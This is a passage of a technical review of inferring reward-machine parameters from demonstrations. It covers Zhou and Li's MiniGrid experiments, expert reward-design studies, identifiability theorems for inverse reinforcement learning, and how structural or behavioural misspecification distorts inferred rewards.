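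It isn't surprising that one demonstration can be enough, since KeyCorridor has only eight amounts to infer and any successful trajectory includes finding the key, unlocking the door and picking up the target. Zhou and Li add that such efficiency is not uncommon in IRL, and that GAIL is similarly efficient on certain control tasks.

### Hand-set numbers in KeyCorridor

The 2022 paper includes one direct comparison with numbers set by hand. Zhou and Li first wrote an ordinary reward machine for KeyCorridor, with no counts and no holes in its guards. They chose these values:

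- 1 for picking up the target (?1)
- 0.5 for unlocking the door (?4)
- 0.1 each for opening a door and dropping the key (?5 and ?6)
- −0.1 each for picking up the key again after unlocking and for closing a door (?7 and ?8)
- 0 for ?2 and ?3

They then put the same values into a symbolic reward machine, revised two of them, and finally let the algorithm infer all eight.

| Machine | Numbers | Outcome |
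|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hand-set | No success after 5 million steps |
| Symbolic | The same | Better |
| Symbolic | ?2 raised to 0.1, ?6 lowered to 0 | Better still |
| Symbolic | Inferred | Best |

The revision appears to give a small bonus for finding the key instead of for dropping it. The revision helped, so the numbers matter even when the program's structure stays the same.

However, the hand-set numbers are a weak baseline. In the appendix, ?2 is the reward for finding the key, so the guard on opening doors tests whether $n \times ({?_8} - {?_5}) + {?_2}$ is greater than 0. With the first set of values, this sum is −0.2 for the first door and lower for every later one. With the revised values, it starts at −0.1. If the machine in this comparison has the same guard, it never rewarded the agent for opening a door while searching for the key. The symbolic machine would then have improved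 on the ordinary one by removing a bonus, not by counting.

Both sets of values would also break the constraint in the appendix, which requires ?5 − ?8 to be at most ?2. In both sets ?5 − ?8 is 0.2, but ?2 is 0 in one and 0.1 in the other. A designer who checked the numbers against the constraint would have raised ?2 to at least 0.2. Zhou and Li don't report how hand-set numbers that satisfy the constraint would have performed.

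### Random numbers that satisfy the constraint

Zhou and Li came closer to such a test with random numbers. They trained the sampler on the constraint penalty alone, without demonstrations, and drew three assignments from it for each task. They then used each assignment to train agents on the larger grids.

| Task | 2021 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Faster and better than the default reward, but slower than the inferred numbers | Some success, but much lower returns than with the inferred numbers |
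| KeyCorridor | Slower than the default reward | No success |
| ObstructedMaze | Competitive early in training, then declining | Not reported |

The inferred numbers did better in every case. The gap was smallest on DoorKey in the 2021 paper and largest on KeyCorridor, where using random numbers was worse than using no intermediate rewards.

The size of the advantage on KeyCorridor is uncertain. In the main text of the 2022 paper, Zhou and Li write that agents with the inferred numbers needed significantly fewer frames on the larger grids than agents on the default reward. In the appendix, where they compare against random numbers, they describe the two as needing a comparable number of frames. The appendix labels its grid S4R4, while the main text uses S4R3 and S6R3, so the grids may differ or the label may be a misprint.

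The "random" assignments aren't an even sample of everything the constraint allows. The constraint penalty stops correcting the sampler as soon as its mean satisfies every condition, so the assignments depend on where the sampler started and where the last correction left it. Some could have had a very small reward for finishing the task, since the constraint allows even 0.

Three draws are also a small sample. If one in five permitted assignments works well, three independent draws would all miss about 51% of the time (0.8³), whereas ten would include at least one good assignment about 89% of the time.

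### Weakening the constraint

Zhou and Li also ran the algorithms with demonstrations but with a weaker constraint or none. On DoorKey, agents without any constraint still learned the task, but they needed more frames than agents with the constraint. In the 2021 paper, the agents without a constraint needed about as many frames as PPO on the default reward. Zhou and Li call this strong evidence for their algorithm, and it is impressive in that these agents never received the default reward. But it also means that the sketch and ten demonstrations did not speed up learning until the designer added the constraint.

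On KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, the 2022 algorithm failed to produce good agents without a constraint. Zhou and Li then tried a constraint that fixes only the sign of each amount. For KeyCorridor, the amounts for picking up the target, finding the key, dropping it after use, unlocking the door and opening doors must be at least 0, and the other three must be at most 0. The designer no longer has to specify, for instance, that finding the key is worth more than opening a door.

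With sign-only constraints, the agents reached about the same returns on both tasks as with the full constraint, and on KeyCorridor they did so in fewer frames. Zhou and Li suggest that the full constraint had excluded some good assignments. With the 2021 algorithm, sign-only constraints on KeyCorridor also beat the default reward, but training was less stable than with the full constraint. Both papers' results indicate that signs can suffice on this task, but they differ on whether the extra comparisons help.

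### What the demonstrations added

On DoorKey, the designer's knowledge seems to have helped more than the demonstrations. In the 2021 paper, random numbers that satisfied the constraint beat the default reward without any demonstrations, while learning from demonstrations without the constraint only matched the default reward. The comparison is rough because the first result comes from the 16-by-16 grid and the second from the 8-by-8 grid. The hand-crafted bonuses that worked so well for Wang and colleagues used no demonstrations either.

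KeyCorridor provides better evidence that the demonstrations helped, since the inferred numbers worked there and the random ones didn't. The signs alone can't explain the success, because the random numbers satisfied a stricter constraint and still failed. The demonstrations may have shown how much each event matters relative to the others, or only moved the amounts away from values too small to be useful. The inferred amounts would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither paper lists them.

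A designer with a simulator could also try twenty permitted assignments and keep the one with the highest default return. This uses no demonstrations but takes up to twenty training runs, while Zhou and Li's algorithms infer the numbers during a single run. If the search found equally good numbers, the benefit of the demonstrations would be less computation. Zhou and Li didn't run this comparison.

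The failure of GAIL and GAN-GCL is only weak evidence about the value of inferring a program's numbers. These methods had no event predicates, so they had to learn from the demonstrations that unlocking a door matters and closing one doesn't. The sketch included both facts from the start, and some of its advantage must come from that information.

Linear IRL on the same events, with the designer's constraint applied to the weights, would have been a fairer baseline. On DoorKey, its reward would differ from the sketch only in the guard on closing the door. Zhou and Li didn't run it on any of the tasks, so their experiments don't show whether the events and the constraint are enough to explain the results or whether the program's guards and counts also helped.

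### Experts setting four numbers by hand

The usual alternative to inferring a reward from demonstrations is trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight driving publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or features until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Language models now do some of this work, but according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), most of the rewards they write are still weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients.

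Booth and colleagues tested how well people do this by giving 30 experts a task called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

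The reward had a fixed form with four open numbers, so the experts were in effect filling the holes in a sketch:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

Each expert had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents to test them. They each received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 experts struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

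A simple reward, with $a$ and $b$ set to 0 and $c$ and $d$ set to 1, matches the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did the task as well as the best policy under the simple reward. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, 14 passed. The other 16, or 53%, rewarded the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

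One expert chose $a = -1$, $b = 0.3$, $c = -0.35$ and $d = 1$. These numbers give the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest for being both, but if food and water are nine steps apart, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. Walking to the food while hungry earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating until thirst returns takes about ten steps and earns about 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty earns −9. The round trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, even assuming the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. Standing at the water earns up to 0.3 per step.

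Booth and colleagues trace such errors to a habit of judging each state separately. While choosing numbers, 83% of the experts ranked the states from best to worst, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. The same habit causes the juggling problem in Door Key.

The symbolic constraint $b \le 0$ could have prevented the endless drinking by ruling out any reward for being hungry. But it would also have excluded $(-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1)$, which worked well with DDQN, one of the learning algorithms in the study. Agents trained with those numbers were free of hunger for an average of 46 steps per episode over all of training. Zhou and Li's full constraint on KeyCorridor may also have excluded numbers that work well.

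Demonstrations could also help. An expert who leaves the water to get food would be giving up reward under the numbers that favour endless drinking, so those numbers would fail the basic condition of IRL. Booth and colleagues didn't test inference from demonstrations, though. They showed that people often choose bad numbers for a fixed structure, which is a reason to want help, but not that an algorithm would choose better ones.

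They also looked for *overfitting*, in which a reward works well with one learning algorithm but not others. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient, because an earlier reward counted as clearly better if it gave four extra steps without hunger per episode with just one of the algorithms. The experts had also tuned their rewards for algorithms and settings of their own choice.

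A larger computer experiment by Booth and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 sets of four numbers and ranked the sets by how well the agents did the task. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the sets again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With $a = b = c = -1$ and $d = 0.1$, for example, agents avoided hunger for roughly 2 to 10 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.99 and 43 to 51 when it was 0.8.

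This is also a problem for inference, because an expert's trajectories show how to do the task but contain no information about which discount factor or learning algorithm the agent will use. If the most useful numbers depend on those choices, demonstrations alone can't identify those numbers. Zhou and Li trained both PPO and AGAC agents on the larger grid with their inferred DoorKey numbers, and both learned faster than with the default reward. But the two kinds of agent share the same network designs, and Zhou and Li list only one discount factor, 0.99.

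## What demonstrations can determine once the structure is fixed

Even when the discount factor and the learning algorithm are settled, demonstrations don't determine all of the numbers, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, which is usually not the case in IRL. Fixing the structure removes some of the ambiguity, and in Door Key we can work out how much.

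### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The Door Key sketch and its constraint both allow this, because every condition, including the guard on closing the door, compares holes only with each other or with 0. Doubling every value in an acceptable assignment therefore gives another acceptable one.

The scale matters only if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them in a known way. In a common model with noise level λ, if one action is worth $x$ more than another, the expert is $e^{x/\lambda}$ times as likely to take it. An expert who chooses one action over another nine times out of ten values it 2.2 more than the other if λ is 1, but only 0.22 more if λ is 0.1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that a rescaled reward can fit equally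 well if the noise level is rescaled to match. Zhou and Li's 2021 algorithm in effect sets the noise level to 1, so the size of the numbers it learns depends partly on how consistent the expert is.

The same review points out that adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. A Door Key episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so an extra 0.1 per step would encourage the agent to avoid the goal. The sketch prevents this by giving 0 for every step without a listed event.

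Potential-based shaping is harder to rule out. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state that is 0 wherever an episode ends. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

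### The main theorem

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They consider an expert who maximises the expected return plus λ times the entropy of the policy, which produces the kind of noisy choices described above. They assume finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities $T$, a known discount factor γ below 1, a known λ, and enough data to know the expert's policy π exactly. Then for every function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward under which π is optimal and $v(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$, including the entropy bonus:

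$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The demonstrations determine the first term, but $v$ can be anything. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. The expert's choices show how much an action is worth in total, but not how much of that comes immediately.

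An expert who never makes mistakes reveals less. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a reward $R$ fits such an expert if there is some function Ψ of the state with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \;\le\; \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

where the two sides are equal exactly when $a$ is one of the expert's optimal actions. Here $S'$ is the next state, and the result assumes that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action. For any action that the expert avoids, the data give only an inequality.

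Recent papers find the same limit in other settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions in episodes of fixed length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood of the demonstrations is flat along every shaping direction, and uses a normalisation to choose one reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that narrowing down the reward further requires either a normalisation like this or a restriction on the reward's form, which a sketch provides.

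### Moving reward from the door to the key

Without discounting, the Door Key sketch still allows one kind of shaping. Let the potential be $c$ while the agent carries the key and the door is locked, and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds $c$ to the reward for picking up the key and subtracts $c$ from the rewards for dropping it and for unlocking the door. The sketch can express all three changes through ?4, ?5 and ?2.

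Suppose the agent drops the key $d$ times before unlocking the door. It must then have picked it up $d + 1$ times. If it reaches the goal without closing the door, its return is

$$?_1 + {?_2} + (d+1)\,{?_4} + d\,{?_5} \;=\; ({?_1} + {?_2} + {?_4}) + d\,({?_4} + {?_5}).$$

Moving $c$ between the holes changes neither bracket. For example, take a *door-heavy* assignment with (?1, ?2, ?4, ?5) = (1, 0.5, 0.2, −0.2). Setting $c$ to 0.3 turns it into a *key-heavy* one, (1, 0.2, 0.5, −0.5). To include door closings, let ?3 be −0.15 in both:

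| What the agent does | Door-heavy | Key-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, unlocks the door, reaches the goal | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, but drops the key once on the way to the door and picks it up again | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Takes the key and runs out of time | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Takes the key, unlocks the door and runs out of time | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Takes the key, unlocks the door, closes it four times, reaches the goal | 1.25 | 1.55 |

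The designer's constraint rules out the key-heavy assignment, which successful demonstrations can't do, because it requires unlocking the door to earn at least as much as picking up the key. Starting from the door-heavy assignment, the constraint still allows any $c$ from −0.5 to 0.15. At −0.5 the assignment is (1, 1, −0.3, 0.3), which penalises picking up the key and rewards dropping it. This assignment satisfies all the conditions that involve only these four holes, but adding the condition ?4 ≥ 0 would exclude it.

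The first bracket of the formula is the same for all successful routes, so without discounting their ranking depends only on ?4 + ?5. An expert's choice among these routes therefore gives information only about this sum, not about the separate values of the four holes.

### Where the equivalence fails

If an agent runs out of time while carrying the key, the episode ends with a potential of $c$ instead of 0, so the changes in potential don't cancel. The sketch would have to subtract $c$ at the time limit to make them cancel, but it has no line that does this.

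**Door closings.** The reward for unlocking the door, ?2, also appears in the guard on closing it. With ?3 at −0.15, the agent is penalized for three closings if ?2 is 0.5, but for only one if ?2 is 0.2. An expert who sometimes closes the door would therefore provide some evidence about ?2, but a competent expert has no reason to close it.

With a discount factor below 1, shaping also subtracts $(1-\gamma)c$ for each step in which the agent carries the key to the locked door without triggering an event. The sketch gives 0 for these steps, so it can't reproduce the shaping exactly. Suppose the agent picks up the key on step 5, unlocks the door on step 10 and reaches the goal on step 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the door-heavy assignment returns 1.475 and the key-heavy one 1.489.

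In principle, discounting removes the shaping ambiguity completely. An agent that turns left four times is back where it started. Because no event has happened, any shaping that the sketch can express must add 0 to each step, which requires Φ(s) = γ⁴Φ(s). For γ below 1, the only solution is Φ(s) = 0. Unlimited demonstrations would therefore determine the reward for every event under the assumptions of Cao and colleagues, if the state includes the count of door closings and there is no time limit.

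In practice, the demonstrations give very weak evidence about which assignment is right. Just after picking up the key in the example, the expert can expect a further return of 1.35 under the door-heavy assignment and 1.06 under the key-heavy one. Wasting a step reduces that return by 1%, which is 0.0135 or 0.0106. Suppose that, if the door-heavy assignment is right, the expert is nine times as likely to make the useful move as to waste the step. At the same noise level, the ratio would be about 5.6 if the key-heavy assignment is right. Ten demonstrations with five steps between key and door contain 50 such choices. The expert would waste about 5 of them under the door-heavy assignment and 7 or 8 under the key-heavy one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

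Still, much more is uncertain if the structure is unknown. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) inferred whole reward machines from an expert's policy. In one test, a simulated robot earned a reward of 1 at every step after stacking blocks in two arrangements in the right order. If it passed through a forbidden arrangement, it got 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random and its behaviour didn't reveal which outcome was better. More than 1,000 structures with up to four machine states fitted the policy. With at most three states, only one structure did, apart from renaming its states, but it was smaller than the true machine.

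### Holes that the expert never triggers

An expert who never drops the key before unlocking the door gives only indirect evidence about ?5. Let $V$ be the return the expert can still expect just after picking up the key. Dropping the key and picking it up again takes two steps and leads back to the same state. For this not to pay, the holes must satisfy

$$?_5 + \gamma\,{?_4} + \gamma^2 V \le V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad {?_5} \le (1-\gamma^2)V - \gamma\,{?_4}.$$

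With ?4 at 0.2, $V$ at 1.35 and a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is about −0.17. The penalty for dropping the key must be at least 0.17 but has no upper limit, so penalties of 0.2 and 50 both fit the demonstrations. Without discounting, the inequality becomes ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. Zhou and Li's constraint already imposes this condition, so the demonstrations add nothing on this point.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help determine the penalty for dropping the key. If the expert is noisy, a long enough record would eventually include some drops, and their frequency would determine the penalty. But an expert who drops the key on 6% of opportunities has about a one in twenty chance of never dropping it in 50 opportunities.

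Zhou and Li's algorithm for symbolic reward machines still returns a number for ?5. Its sampler fits the holes to a neural reward that is low for actions the agent takes and the expert doesn't. The penalty for dropping the key therefore probably depends on the constraint, how often the agent dropped the key during training, and how long training lasted.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with such gaps by adding rules. One rule penalises rewards that make an action look optimal when no demonstrator took it. Another picks the remaining reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. Both rules are reasonable, but like the symbolic constraint, they come from the designer rather than the data.

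### The best policy and the speed of learning

Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended application. If the designer only wants the optimal policy, it doesn't matter whether the penalty for dropping the key is 0.2 or 50. But the size of the penalty can matter a great deal to an agent that is still learning. With a penalty of 50, an agent that drops the key by chance early in training may learn never to touch it.

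Some numbers change which policy is optimal. If ?4 + ?5 is greater than 0, an agent can gain by juggling the key, so an expert who doesn't juggle is evidence against such values. Demonstrations are least informative about numbers that affect only how quickly an agent finds the optimal policy. Without discounting, the assignment (1, 0, 0, 0), which rewards only the goal, ranks all successful episodes exactly as the door-heavy assignment does, since ?4 + ?5 is 0 in both. The expert's choice among successful routes therefore can't show whether the reward includes bonuses for the key and the door. But designers write sketches largely to get those bonuses, which can determine whether an agent learns the task at all.

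Identifiability theory doesn't explain why the inferred parameter values worked so much better than random ones on KeyCorridor. The demonstrations may have ruled out values that make the wrong policy optimal. How the algorithm chose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well may also have helped.

### Several experts and varied environments

Demonstrations of the same reward under different conditions can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two noisy experts with the same reward determine it, up to an added constant, if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. In Door Key, a shift of $c$ leaves the behavior of an expert with a discount factor of 0.99 unchanged only if the reward also includes a penalty of $0.01c$ for each step of carrying the key. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty would have to be $0.2c$, so no single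 reward can include the shift and leave both experts' behavior unchanged.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action $a$, let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

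$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

There are $2n$ unknowns, one for each pair of state and expert, and the missing 1 corresponds to the constant. In a simulated grid world with 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. They assumed the experts' policies were known exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how many demonstrations are needed to recover the reward.

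No number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. Rolland and colleagues show this with an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model has 400 states, so the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had only 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (output, remaining capital and investment), two experts determined all three weights exactly. This is the closest result to a sketch with fixed events and open amounts, and it shows that a correct structure can provide information that additional experts can't.

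Rewards that are not identifiable can still transfer to new environments. In another grid world, a wind of varying direction pushed the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after observing experts under four wind patterns, Rolland and colleagues could use the reward they recovered to train an optimal agent for a new pattern. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is one of the players and varies the environment the other player faces.

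For Door Key, larger grids or new layouts alone wouldn't reveal the shift between door and key, because without discounting or timeouts the shift preserves the optimal policies in all of them. Revealing it would require a layout where the agent can pick up the key and never unlock the door. Suppose the goal is on the agent's side of the door, ten steps away, and fetching the key on the way takes four extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour lowers the discounted goal reward from 0.914 to 0.878. If the agent reaches the key on its sixth step, the detour increases the total discounted reward only if ?4 is more than about 0.04.

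An expert who cares only about the goal would walk past the key. That demonstration would show that ?4 is at most about 0.04, which rules out a bonus of 0.2. Better data would bring the inferred reward closer to what the expert values, but could also remove the bonuses the designer wanted for faster learning.

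## Where a fixed structure builds in a wrong assumption

More varied demonstrations help find the right values for the holes, but only if such values exist. In *structural misspecification*, no hole assignment expresses the reward the designer intended, though the learned values can still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

### Six kinds of wrong assumption

The designer can leave an event out of the sketch. Suppose part of the floor in Door Key is wet and the expert walks around it. A sketch with no line for wet floor can't penalise an agent for stepping there, so the values learned for the sketch's holes have to account for the expert's detour.

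An event predicate can also be faulty. Suppose the designer's test for "the agent unlocked the door" returns true whenever the door opens. An expert opens the door only once, so the test is right in every demonstration, but a learning agent can keep closing and reopening the door. With ?2 at 0.4 and ?3 at −0.1, each of the first three rounds of closing and reopening earns 0.3, and every later one earns 0.4 because the guard stops penalising the closings. Forty rounds earn 15.7, while the goal might be worth 1. In MiniGrid, a predicate can read the simulator's exact state. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of rewards for robots, that the variables a reward program needs are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable in the real world, so faulty predicates are more likely there.

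A fixed structure can assume the wrong order of subtasks. For KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li list three rules about order that hold "in most situations". The agent opens a door before it picks up the key, opens a door before it unlocks the locked one, and drops the key between unlocking the door and picking up the target. A designer might build the first rule into a reward machine by adding an initial stage that ends only when the agent opens a door. An agent that starts next to the key then earns nothing for picking it up right away, and a demonstration that starts this way provides no information about what the key is worth.

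Conditions on the history can fail in a similar way. The KeyCorridor program penalises picking up a key after unlocking the door. This makes sense with one locked door, but with two locked doors and a key for each, the agent has to pick up the second key after unlocking the first door, and the program penalises this necessary step.

A cap on rewards may suit only the training environment. With the earlier values for KeyCorridor (0.5 for finding the key, 0.1 for opening a door and −0.1 for closing one), the guard limits the reward to two door openings. If the key is behind the sixth door, the agent gets nothing for opening the third through sixth. Rewarding all six would require smaller values, such as 0.04 for opening a door and −0.04 for closing one. Zhou and Li concede that the program may not transfer if the number of doors changes much.

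Their tests barely address this limit. The three KeyCorridor grids are 7, 10 and 16 squares across, which matches three rooms in a row with shared walls if each room is 3, 4 or 6 squares wide, including its walls. So the larger grids had bigger rooms, not more of them. The grid labelled S4R4 would have a fourth row of rooms if the label isn't a misprint, but the inferred numbers beat the default reward there only in the 2021 paper.

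The sixth assumption is that the expert acts optimally. If the expert closes every door out of habit, an algorithm that assumes this treats the habit as a preference. In Door Key, the constraint keeps the reward for closing the door at or below 0, so fitting these demonstrations shrinks the designer's intended penalty towards 0.

### How blame moves to the holes that exist

The wet floor shows what happens to the numbers. Suppose the wall in Door Key has a locked door and also an open gap, and the floor in the gap is wet. The expert values reaching the goal at ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and stepping on wet floor at −2.08, and doesn't care about the door. Under the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, with only three possible trajectories, the demonstrations look like this:

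| Trajectory | Expert's true reward | Demonstrations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door, go to the goal | 2.08 | 8 |
| Cross the wet gap, go to the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Run out of time | 0 | 1 |

The designer's sketch has two holes, ?1 for reaching the goal and ?2 for unlocking the door. The expert crosses the gap to the goal exactly as often as it runs out of time. In the sketch, these trajectories differ only in whether they reach the goal, so the fit sets ?1 to 0. The expert goes through the door eight times as often as it does either of these, so the fit sets ?2 to 2.08. These values reproduce the demonstrations exactly, but they assign all of the goal's value to the door. An agent trained on them has no reason to continue to the goal once it has unlocked the door.

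Zhou and Li's rule that ?1 must be at least as large as every other hole prevents the worst of this. The best fit that satisfies the rule sets both holes to 1.34. An agent then has a reason to reach the goal, but it also earns 1.34 for unlocking a door that has no value in itself. In a new layout where the gap is dry, it may fetch the key and unlock the door even though it could walk through the gap.

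The constraint also makes the error visible, because the constrained program predicts 75%, 20% and 5% for the three trajectories instead of 80%, 10% and 10%. With ten demonstrations, though, nobody could distinguish this gap from chance.

### Three structures for ObstructedMaze

Zhou and Li directly compared structures in their work on ObstructedMaze, although they didn't set out to study misspecification. In each paper, they designed three structures for the task. In the 2021 paper, they compared the three only in the two-room maze and showed the results as learning curves, without ranking the structures in the text. In the 2022 paper, they also tried all three in the nine-room maze.

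All three of the 2022 structures give small rewards for exploratory steps, such as opening boxes and moving balls, up to a limit. They differ in what happens after that:

- SRM1 rewrites past rewards each time the agent unlocks a door, so that only the steps that led to the unlocking earn anything.
- SRM2 leaves past rewards alone. It stops rewarding exploration once the agent's total for opening and unlocking doors reaches a limit set by the reward for finding the target.
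- SRM3 also leaves past rewards alone, without that extra limit.

Zhou and Li inferred the numbers for each structure in the two-room maze, where SRM1 produced the best agents. They then used the finished rewards to train new agents in the nine-room maze, where SRM2 and SRM3 outperformed SRM1. Zhou and Li suggest that rewriting may make the rewards too sparse for an agent to learn from in a large maze.

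For example, suppose the agent opens two boxes, finds a key in each and unlocks the first door. SRM1 cancels the reward for the second box because that key played no part in unlocking this door. The agent gets a reward for the second box only if it later unlocks the second door. Otherwise, it receives nothing for a useful step, and it has more chances to lose rewards this way in a maze with more doors.

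Zhou and Li didn't test this explanation, though they could have, for instance by counting how often agents received a reward. The inferred values could also be responsible. Each structure had its own values from the small maze, and those of SRM1 may have suited the nine-room maze less well. Inferring the values again in the nine-room maze would separate the two explanations. In the 2021 paper, the program that Zhou and Li moved to the nine-room maze also rewrote past rewards, yet agents trained on it did better than agents trained on the default reward.

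SRM1 identifies the useful steps more accurately than the other two, at least once a door is open. But Zhang and colleagues warn against judging a reward by accuracy alone, because an accurate measure of progress may be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. SRM2 is an example of the second case. Zhou and Li chose it for their main results in the large maze, even though its limit on door rewards should matter more with nine rooms than with two.

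### Small errors about the expert

An IRL algorithm can also infer the wrong reward if it is built on a wrong assumption about how the expert acts. IRL relies on a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and inverts it to infer the reward from the expert's behaviour. The rule might be that the expert always acts optimally, or that the expert is more likely to take better actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if the rule is slightly wrong.

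Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The measure first removes differences that don't affect the ranking, such as potential-based shaping and overall scale, and then compares what remains. Skalse and Abate describe an error of 0.5 as very large.

| What the algorithm gets wrong | Guarantee on the inferred reward |
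|---|---|
| The discount factor, by any amount | None below 0.5 |
| The probabilities of moving between states, by any amount | None below 0.5 |
| The expert's policy, by a small amount | None below 1 |
| The expert's noise level, by any amount | The ranking of policies is still correct |

The first result holds in any environment where actions make some difference. The third applies to behavioural models where a small change in the reward makes a small change in the policy.

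Door Key shows why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose the expert uses 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99. The expert takes the shortest route to a goal worth 1, which is optimal at either value. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the algorithm's assumption, so a reward with a potential of 100 for carrying the key to the locked door fits equally well. The shaping adds 99 for picking up the key, −1 for each step of carrying it and −100 for unlocking the door.

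With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and keeps it forever gains nothing, because the later penalties exactly cancel the reward of 99 for picking it up. With the expert's own discount factor of 0.98, those penalties add up to only 49, so keeping the key is worth 50. Unlocking the door five steps after picking up the key and reaching the goal ten steps later is worth only about 5.5, so the agent would learn never to open the door.

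The third result applies even to someone who watches the right policy but sees too little of it. For example, an expert could be so noisy that it chooses an action worth 0.01 more than the alternative with a probability of only 50.25%. If the action were worth 0.01 less than the alternative, the probability would be 49.75%. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, but telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 108,000 observed choices.

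These worst cases show that small errors can lead to very wrong rewards, not that they usually do. The result about the noise level goes back to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate. It makes sense because changing the noise level only rescales the reward, which the Door Key sketch allows. A sketch that compares a hole with a fixed number, such as 0.2, can lose this protection against a wrong noise level.

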